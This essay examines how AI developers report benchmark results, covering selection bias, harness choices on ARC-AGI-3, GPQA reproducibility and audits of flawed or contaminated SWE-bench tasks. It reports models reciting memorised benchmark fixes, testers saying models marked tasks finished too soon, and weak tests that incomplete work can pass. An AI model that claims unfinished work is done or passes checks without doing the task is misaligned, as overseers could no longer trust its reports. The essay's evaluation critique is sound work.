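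A lab that runs a rival's model itself tests both models under the same conditions, but it has little incentive to find the settings that suit its competitor. Anthropic handled this well on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It had switched to a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, because its old one ran out of time more often. The benchmark's maintainers had measured GPT-5.5 at 81% in the new harness, and Anthropic measured it at 83% with the same settings. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product, and Anthropic published that score because it was the most favourable to OpenAI of the three. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 84.3%, a lead of less than a point on 89 tasks, which is far too small to show that it is the better model.

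Whether a lab copies a rival's published score or re-runs the test itself can decide who leads. For HealthBench Professional, a medical test, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself, using its own GPT-5.4 as the grader and adjusting for the length of answers. Fable 5 scored 60.9%, below Astra's 63.4%. Anthropic had published 66.0% for Mythos 5, so a Claude model would have led on this test if OpenAI had copied that number. The two Claude figures aren't directly comparable, since Fable 5's filters may divert some medical questions to a weaker model and the grading may differ. OpenAI says it followed the test's intended procedure, and it tested the version that customers can use.

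Even a fair correction to a benchmark can make scores harder to compare, as happened with BenchCAD, which asks models to write code for three-dimensional parts. Anthropic found that the official prompt mislabelled the camera positions in the pictures and that the grader rejected some valid shapes. It noticed the grading fault in answers from models like GPT-5.5, so fixing it helped a competitor. Anthropic also left out 26 faulty records among 17,900, and it proposed the prompt and grading changes to the benchmark's owners. In September, OpenAI published a table with scores of 95.9% for Astra and 84.3% for Fable 5.1, and noted in a footnote that the Claude scores reflected three modifications described by Anthropic. OpenAI does not say whether Astra's score does too.

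A third option is to have the benchmark's owner test every model. Anthropic did this for OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about old US Treasury documents owned by the software company Databricks. When Anthropic ran the benchmark itself, it supplied the documents as extracted text, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 66.2%. Databricks had the models read the pages as images and got 57.9% for Fable 5, 52.6% for GPT-5.5 and 48.1% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic put the Databricks figures in its summary table. They are lower, but they include GPT-5.5 under the same conditions. They also make the new model's gain over Opus 4.8 look much larger, at 9.8 points instead of 0.9. Both gains could be real, because the setups test different skills, and a customer whose documents are already text should expect the smaller one.

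Developers also choose the instructions their own models receive. FrontierCode penalises patches that ignore a project's conventions or change unrelated code. For this test, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message telling it to follow established conventions, avoid unrelated cleanup and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says the message resembles part of the one Astra receives in Codex and that nobody optimised it for the test. Codex users would therefore get similar instructions, but developers who connect to the model directly would have to write their own. Even with the extra message, Astra effectively tied with Fable 5 on the main set, scoring 53.3% to Fable 5's 53.5%.

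Missing scores need as much care as reported ones. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* warned that missing rivals limited what readers could compare, and 13 of the 37 rows in that announcement have no score from another company. Some gaps have a good explanation. OpenAI left other labs' results out of a customer-service test because those labs had adjusted the prompts, and left Claude Fable models out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. Refusals can also distort reported scores. OpenAI noted in November that Fable 5.2's result on Agents' Last Exam excluded nine tasks that a fallback model had answered.

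### The luck of the best result

In April, OpenAI ran its models at one effort setting, xhigh. In September, it reported "the maximum at any effort" for each test. It didn't give the number of runs in either announcement. In June, Anthropic by default set effort to the maximum and averaged five trials. Exceptions included some coding tests, which it ran at the second-highest setting or lower, and Toolathlon, for which it used three trials.

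Reporting the best of several results introduces a selection bias, even when everyone acts honestly. Suppose that a lab trains ten variants of a model and that all of them would pass exactly 80% of an unlimited supply of tasks. The lab tests each on 500 tasks, so each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. Some variants will be lucky and others unlucky. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

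1.54 × 1.8 ≈ 2.8 points

The lab would typically pick a variant that scored about 82.8% and announce that figure, although the model's real ability is 80%. On fresh tasks, the extra 2.8 points would disappear on average. A competitor that tested only one variant of equal ability would appear nearly 3 points behind.

A lab would probably test all ten variants on the same 500 tasks, so their errors would be partly correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the expected advantage from picking the best variant falls to about 2.0 points. The most reliable way to remove this advantage is to choose the variant using one set of tasks and report its score on another.

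Reporting a model's best score across effort settings makes less difference when more computation clearly helps, because the highest setting will score best anyway. It matters more when scores level off as computation increases. On Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, Anthropic ran Fable 5 at every effort level and reported the best result, which came from the "high" setting, below the maximum. Fable 5 still earned slightly less than Opus 4.8.

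Choosing which benchmarks to show has a similar effect. If two companies' models are equally good and each has an even chance of winning any one of 24 tests, each company has a 97% chance of winning at least eight. Both could then publish an eight-row table with no losses.

The best-known dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking of models by user votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased variants there and could choose which results to make public. They counted 27 variants that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. LMArena replied that it had been open about pre-release testing, that every developer was welcome to submit models, and that a company does not treat its competitors unfairly by submitting more models.

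LMArena's reply is a reasonable defence of the testing itself. If users really prefer one of 27 variants, releasing that one is good for them, and it deserves its higher rank. But the winner's score will be partly luck if it comes from the same votes the company used to choose it. Votes collected after the choice don't have this problem. Equal access also helps less if, in practice, only large companies can afford to build dozens of variants.

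### Tests that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI's April announcement includes three internal tests: Expert-SWE, a set of investment-banking tasks and a set of cybersecurity challenges. OpenAI gives no scores for other companies' models on any of them. On Expert-SWE, GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI says the test consists of long coding tasks that would take a human an estimated median of 20 hours, but it does not say how many there are. By the usual formula, a lead of 4.6 points at these pass rates would need about 750 tasks to be statistically significant, or about 375 if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5. Writing that many tasks would be expensive. The test may be larger than one would expect, or the improvement may be partly chance, and outsiders cannot tell which without knowing the number of tasks.

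OpenAI left all three tests out of the September tables and introduced other internal ones on design, data science, database migration and medicinal chemistry. When a lab drops an internal test, others can't keep tracking progress on it as they could with a public one. One improvement is that three of the new tests include scores for Claude models.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives a similar example from Anthropic, which launched Claude Opus 4.7 with an internal evaluation of autonomous coding that compared the model only with its predecessor. Ganhotra proposes that every published score should come with an audit trail covering how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the benchmark's owner did about leaks and how uncertain the result is. Most of this could be published without revealing the tasks, so the need for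 secrecy is no reason to withhold it.

Secrecy does have a benefit, because models may have memorised public tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published footnotes about this possibility for coding tests. In cybersecurity, OpenAI worried that exposure to old software flaws might have inflated Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, so it built an internal version from 20 flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it. Some of these flaws may not be exploitable under the test's rules, so a perfect score may be impossible, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about the 100%. OpenAI's table gives GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, but OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that a limit on the number of turns held the model back and that it scored 11.5% with looser limits.

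However, keeping a test internal only keeps its answers off the public internet. The company can still use the test, deliberately or not, to guide training, and can decide whether to publish the results after seeing them. Internal results are most convincing when they are unfavorable to the company. On the old version of Anthropic's *Real-World Finance*, which has 53 tasks, Fable 5 scored 70.0% and the earlier Mythos Preview scored 70.9%. On the new version, which has 294 tasks, a Claude model compared pairs of answers and preferred Fable 5's to Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic expects to stop reporting the old version. The larger test is probably better, and Anthropic published both results, but a reader who saw only the new one would not know that the improvement depended on how Anthropic measured it.

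CursorBench is harder to classify as third-party or internal. Cursor, a coding tool company, builds the test from real requests by its staff and others and runs it in its own product. According to Anthropic, Cursor measured Fable 5 at 72.9% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%. Outsiders can't inspect the tasks, but neither model's developer produced the scores. Ganhotra notes that in May, Cursor used the same benchmark to promote its own model, Composer 2.5. CursorBench is therefore a third-party test when it compares Claude with GPT, but an internal one when it includes Composer, because Cursor is then scoring its own model.

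### Customers' praise

Launch announcements also quote customers. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release, and OpenAI quoted a handful of them, all enthusiastic. One was a vice president at NVIDIA, whose statement noted that the model runs on NVIDIA's chips. For Astra, the trading firm Jane Street and the coding company Cognition both reported state-of-the-art results on internal tests. These statements are in effect more internal benchmarks, but they include no scores.

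Some of the praise describes a small experiment. Dan Shipper, the founder of the media company Every, had spent days on a fault in an app before one of the company's best engineers rewrote part of it. Shipper then gave the broken version to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Only GPT-5.5 produced the kind of rewrite the engineer had chosen. The problem was real and probably had no published answer for the model to have memorised, but it was one task, and OpenAI chose which partners' stories to tell. If 200 partners each try one hard task, some are bound to see an impressive success even if the new model is only slightly better.

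Such quotations can leave out other testers' complaints, as with GPT-6.2 in November. OpenAI's announcement quoted the legal AI company Harvey about a large improvement on Harvey's own benchmark. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that other early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks that the models marked as finished too soon. OpenAI said that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements, and acknowledged that it had more to do. Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that feedback on Astra was still mostly negative, but called the model highly intelligent.

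Complaints, like praise, are not a random sample, since annoyed users may be more likely to post. Outside tests partly support both sides. Astra gained 5 points on Artificial Analysis' general index but none on the index for coding agents, where Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor. Most of Sol's decline came from a test of answering questions about code, on which it dropped 14 points because it left out important facts more often.

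## When a developer's score can be reproduced: GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-3

The simplest way to check a developer-reported score is to run the test again. Epoch AI reran GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test that Artificial Analysis dropped in September 2026, on eight models, and its scores were all within 3 points of the published ones. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, in two harnesses. Astra scored 99.9% in one, matching OpenAI's result, and 62.7% in the other.

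### Eight scores on a science exam

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions. The model reads a question, reasons about it and picks one of four answers. Epoch AI looked at models released between 2023 and 2025 and took the best model from each of eight developers that it had tested itself. It then compared the result of its own standardised runs with the published score:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points |
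|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

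For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference by the standard error of its own score. The largest differences, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large, were each about one standard error, well short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

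This check would catch a large exaggeration but not a small one. The standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a difference had to reach about 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Those errors also include chance variation in which questions are in the test, which affects both scores equally because everyone uses the same 198. A difference of 2 or 3 points could therefore be real, perhaps because the developer used a better prompt. Six of the seven developer-published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, six or more would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher, but the difference is much too small to call them misleading.

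In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) recalls that Meta denied boosting Llama 4's results by testing an internal version, and that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" them. Yet Meta's GPQA score for the model differed from Epoch AI's by no more than chance could explain. A score that holds up on one test is little guarantee of the same developer's other scores, and Epoch AI warns that its finding may not extend beyond GPQA.

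Rerunning the test can't detect contamination either, because a model that had memorised the answers would score as high in Epoch AI's run as in its developer's.

By September 2026, GPQA scores were of little use for ranking models, even when reproducible. OpenAI listed six models scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%. Astra led Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.7 points, a difference of one or two questions.

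### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The model receives each screen as text and chooses an action. It must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win. About 500 members of the public played the games before release. For each level, ARC Prize set the human baseline at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model's score depends on how its action count compares with that baseline, so a model that finishes a level only after long trial and error loses credit.

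ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a "Standard" harness, which is the same for every company's models, and a "Provider Adapter", which uses features a developer built for its own models. The two differ mostly in memory. OpenAI had already examined this difference in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%.

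As OpenAI described it in July, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discards a model's private reasoning after every action. The model still sees its past moves and the brief notes it wrote with them. If it works out on its fortieth move that one button lengthens a bridge and another rotates it, but doesn't write that down, it has to work it out again. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also deletes the oldest messages, including the early moves. ARC Prize says that its Standard harness provides everything needed to solve each game and lets a model keep notes throughout, but leaves it to the model to decide what to write down.

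With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning from move 40 is still available on move 41. OpenAI's system carries it from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, the system summarises it and continues from the summary (compaction), so the model keeps a condensed version of its early discoveries instead of losing them.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, on games that it does not make public:

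| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

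More reasoning usually helped a great deal in the Standard harness but hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, where Astra with no reasoning effort beat its best Standard score by 34 points. It seems that Astra could already solve the games and that much of the extra reasoning in the Standard harness went into recovering what it had lost. Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model that can't think privately does more of its thinking in visible text, which the harness keeps.

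The 99.9% is also the best of six results. Forlini reports that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, the score ARC Prize measured at maximum effort. The published figure matches the run at high effort. The change is probably due to OpenAI's policy of reporting the best score at any effort level, and a 1.3-point difference this close to 100% matters little in practice.

So OpenAI's score is real, and the benchmark's owner measured it. The trouble starts with the scores beside it.

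### The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra in its own harness, which "changes two settings to better match real-world performance". It does not mention there that Sol's score came from the official harness.

This misled some reporters. The programmer Simon Willison gave both of Astra's scores and named the harnesses, but The Next Web reported 99.9% against 7.8% without mentioning the harnesses. The site later acknowledged the error in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which calls 62.7% against 7.8% the like-for-like comparison.

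OpenAI may have published an estimate for Sol in the better harness. On launch day, a Hacker News user, intenex, quoted a note on OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 scorecard that estimated Sol would score "in the ballpark of ~30%". The footnote to the table has no such estimate, and a forum comment is weak evidence for the wording. But the number is plausible. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction in July, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The same proportional increase would raise the official 7.8% to about 22%, and the same 25-point increase would raise it to about 33%.

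With 30% as a rough figure, the gain from Sol to Astra looks like this:

| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's table, different harnesses | 7.8% | 99.9% | 92 |
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% | 55 |
| OpenAI's harness for both | About 30% | 99.9% | About 70 |

The new model accounts for between 55 and 70 of the 92 points, and the harness for the rest. We can't be more exact because the two effects interact. A better memory helps a model more if the model has worked out something worth remembering, and no score can rise above 100%. TNW's headline therefore goes too far in attributing the number to the harness and not the model. Sol had the same two settings in July and still scored below 40% on the public games.

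Part of Astra's gain in the Standard harness may come from better note-taking. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for its notes. For example, it wrote a sequence of planned changes to moving parts as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other models did something similar, but less precisely. Precise shorthand is a large advantage in a harness that keeps only notes. Taking good notes is a real skill, but it is not quite the same as understanding the games better.

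The lead over Claude Opus 5 is harder to judge. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level. The Strands Agents team, which makes an open-source kit for building AI agents, says Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness. These harnesses may give a model much more help than OpenAI's two settings do, so the results don't prove that Opus 5 is as good as Astra at these games. But they do show that a score near 100% in one harness and 30.2% in another are not evidence of a 70-point lead.

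### Which harness is fair

OpenAI defends its own harness on the grounds that customers get the same settings. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex both do this. Any developer can use the same settings through the Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for software built on its models. OpenAI therefore argues that a harness that discards reasoning tests the model under conditions it was not trained for and most users will never see. OpenAI was also puzzled that Sol, which had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, did so badly at simple puzzles. OpenAI's settings tripled Sol's score on the public games and cut the text it produced to a sixth.

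François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he distinguished harnesses built to solve the benchmark, which ARC Prize forbids, from general settings available to every customer, which it allows. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered that acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost. OpenAI's launch table doesn't meet that condition. It lists Astra's settings only in a footnote, omits the cost and doesn't show that Sol ran under different settings.

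The headline on The Decoder's article is misleading because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the official leaderboard. In the official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% on the leaderboard. If Sol would have scored about 30% on the leaderboard with the better settings, the two models were roughly level.

ARC Prize gives two reasons for keeping the Standard harness. First, it gives every model the same minimal interface, so results can be compared across companies. Second, ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help. After all, a person who knew their memory would be wiped after every move would take careful notes.

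But the same interface disadvantages some models more than others. When the harness discards earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on it loses more than a model trained to write everything down. There was also some doubt in July about whether the interface had been the same for all models. The Decoder says ARC Prize may have used an older type of connection for OpenAI's models, without features that Anthropic's already had.

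The Standard score is probably better for ranking models, and the Provider Adapter score is the better guide for a customer who will use OpenAI's own tools. A customer whose software switches between several companies' models may get results closer to the Standard score. OpenAI says it had been surprised before by low scores on a public benchmark, which turned out to come from a generic harness that dropped reasoning. If evaluators use such harnesses, some customers presumably do too.

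ARC Prize now reports both, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines each harness in its notes, so a reader can compare models under the same conditions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a provider adapter, so the benchmark is saturated for OpenAI's best models under those conditions. The winning entry in ARC Prize's separate competition for programs that can run offline scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

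### A milestone that the general index missed

ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledged that it had been wrong.

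Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, though far below 99.9%, suggests that it did at least as well as a typical human tester while working with a poor memory. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, because most people are less efficient than the baseline on some levels or don't finish them. The comparison is only approximate because the 62.7% comes from a different set of games.

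ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It said its games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, don't represent the complexity of the real world. Its co-founder Mike Knoop said there was not yet enough evidence to call the model AGI, though OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been willing to do so. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, disagreed with Brockman in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but called the model impressive. He thought the main unknown was how robust Astra's ability to model an unfamiliar world would prove.

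Results from Artificial Analysis in the same week give some reason for that caution. Astra scored 61.2 on the Intelligence Index, below Claude Fable 5.1's 65.7 and practically level with Sol's 60.9. Astra thus gained 55 points on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness but almost nothing on a broad average. TNW's account of the separate tests shows that gains on some were offset by losses on others. Astra gave false answers much less often on a test of factual knowledge (51%, down from 92%) and improved on long office projects. It got worse on another test of professional tasks, on simulated banking support, on scientific programming and on reasoning over long texts. At maximum effort it also cost 75% more per task than Sol.

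These results are consistent with ARC Prize's, because learning the rules of a new game is one ability and the index covers many others. The index also had problems. It still included GPQA Diamond when Astra came out, and after the October revision Astra was only a point behind the leader. But the ARC-AGI-3 score gave a customer who wanted help with banking support in September little reason to expect an improvement.

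### Why answers are easier to reproduce than actions

On GPQA Diamond, the harness only sends each question and records the letter the model chooses. There are no tools that could fail, and each question is independent, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next. Two evaluators who word the prompt slightly differently will still give the model nearly the same task.

An agent's mistakes and omissions accumulate. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and better memory raises the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 99.5%. This would raise a score on single questions by 1.5 points, but it would raise the success rate on the 50-step task from about 36% (0.98⁵⁰) to 78% (0.995⁵⁰). Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller, but two settings that would hardly matter on an exam could still change an agentic score by tens of points.

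Anyone can download GPQA Diamond and run it cheaply. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize spent at least $17,000 on each run of Astra, and nobody else can run the private games without its cooperation. The public therefore depends on ARC Prize to check scores on those games.

Reported scores can change even on tests with a simple answer format. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had lowered Fable 5.1's score on this test from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. OpenAI's table now gives 87.8% again. These scores, and the others in that row of the table, are consistent with a test of 41 problems, so the drop of almost 10 points corresponds to four problems. Sol's score also fell, from 83% to 80.5%, and then returned to 83%. Astra's stayed at 97.6% throughout, so its lead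 temporarily looked larger.

OpenAI also raised two Claude scores on a medical test, so the changes didn't all favour OpenAI. It told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it made the corrections so the numbers would reflect the models customers can use. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, said companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for their marketing. They also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many items were in its internal test of false statements, on which Astra's error rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day.

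Either account could be true of a given change, and outsiders can't tell which from the numbers alone. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, thought such late changes were normal but wanted companies to say what had changed in the test whenever they revised a score.

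## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: two coding tests adopted and withdrawn

Rerunning a benchmark can confirm a score but not show whether the tasks were fair. OpenAI audited the tasks of two coding benchmarks in 2026. In February it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped to create, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Anthropic then announced a 21-point lead over OpenAI on SWE-Bench Pro. In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark.

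### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

A SWE-bench task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on GitHub. A developer then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that fixes the problem and comes with tests. The benchmark's creators give the model the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. They hide the developer's fix, called the gold patch, and the project's tests, which they use to grade the model's solution.

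Open-source projects supply thousands of such tasks with little extra work. Their weakness is that the person who wrote the tests knew the fix and the person who reported the issue usually didn't, so the tests can require details that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI gave an example when it introduced Verified in August 2024. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored a setting called "copy". The project's developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test checks for a warning with the exact two sentences they chose. A model that is given only the issue has almost no chance of writing the same two sentences.

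OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and a severe rating from any one of them excluded it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. OpenAI picked 500 of these, keeping as many of the long tasks as it could. GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. It also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the gain didn't come only from dropping hard tasks.

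OpenAI published all the developers' ratings. It also warned that models had probably seen the tasks in training, since all of them came from public code.

### The February audit

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems:

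| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

The task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. The issue is a request to show type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds) in the diagrams that the tool pyreverse draws of a program's classes. The original fix added a helper function named get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. A model that adds the type hints correctly but uses a different function name gets an import error, so the tests never run.

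Wide tests tend to appear when one pull request fixes several things. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the pull request fixed three faults in one function. The task description given to the model mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three.

Many faults survived the strict screening of 2024, probably in part because the models of that time rarely got far enough to run into them. GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the tasks, presumably mostly because of its own limits rather than faults in the tasks. Once models solve most of the fair tasks, the unfair ones account for much of the remaining failures.

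The test setup, as well as faulty tasks, held scores down. Eleven days before OpenAI published its audit, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, environments and token limits in its own version of the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly.

The audit was also likely to miss tests that are too lenient, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and o3 would probably have passed a lenient test every time. METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the passing patches is more direct evidence on whether tests are too lenient. It covers 95 tasks and five models, and accounts for maintainers sometimes rejecting the original human fix.

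### Passing tasks that should be nearly impossible

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, so if no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Yet the website Tech Jack Solutions reported in June that Vals AI had measured Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. At that score, Fable 5 failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's auditors considered extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human.

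One explanation is memorisation. OpenAI tested for this by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. In the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

All three models had clearly been trained on some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 produced one gold patch from a fragment of its task description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another patch changed and quoted a code comment verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from the task's ID alone.

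These examples prove contamination but not its extent. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the tasks each model could recall, so nobody can subtract the effect from a score. Even a model that can recite a fix when prompted for it may not use it during a normal attempt.

There is some evidence that GPT-5.2 used memorized information. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. An experienced Django developer might know that too, so it's hard to call this cheating. But memorized details like this don't help a company whose code has never been public.

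Another explanation is that a model guessed the name correctly. The pylint tests import get_annotation together with the function get_visibility, so a model that follows the project's naming habits could arrive at the right name on its own. Newer models are probably better at such guesses, and reading a project's conventions is a real programming skill.

The auditors may also have been too strict. Epoch AI's earlier review estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid, and closer to 5% if programmers are expected to know a project's conventions. If 5% are invalid, a model could score 95% without passing any of them, but if 10% are, it would have to pass at least 25 of them. I don't think the evidence settles how much each explanation contributes, but under any of them, a rise from 85% to 95% is weak evidence of how much better a model has become at fixing bugs.

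### A replacement built to avoid the same faults

Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 with defences against contamination and unfair tests. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 come from other open-source projects and are held out, and 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. The open-source projects all have licences, such as the GPL, that require anyone who distributes software containing the code to share their own source. Scale AI expected these licences to discourage companies from training on the code.

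To make the tests fair, people rewrote each task as a problem statement with a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the functions that the tests call. This should have prevented cases like get_annotation. The tasks are also much bigger, with the average solution changing 107 lines across four files.

SWE-Bench Pro separated models well at first. GPT-5 led with 23.3%, while the best models scored over 70% on Verified. OpenAI recommended Pro in February because the company's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in Pro than in Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch for a Pro task. Within a day, an outside reviewer of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks warned against the switch and reported that many of the tests barely checked the intended feature.

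The top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but some of this rise did not come from better models. GPT-5, which had the original 23.3%, scores 41.8% at high reasoning effort on Scale Labs' current leaderboard. Scale Labs limited some runs to 50 turns and a fixed cost, and allowed others 250 turns with no cost limit. Looser limits and more reasoning could account for about 18 of the 57 points.

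### The July audit and the noise ceiling

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its own environment, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

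Narrow and wide tests appeared again, now called "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". Some prompts were also wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description asks for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

The remaining category was low-coverage tests, which check so little that incomplete work can pass. Scale AI later found a clear case in Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task is to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests only check how the code handles errors, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes.

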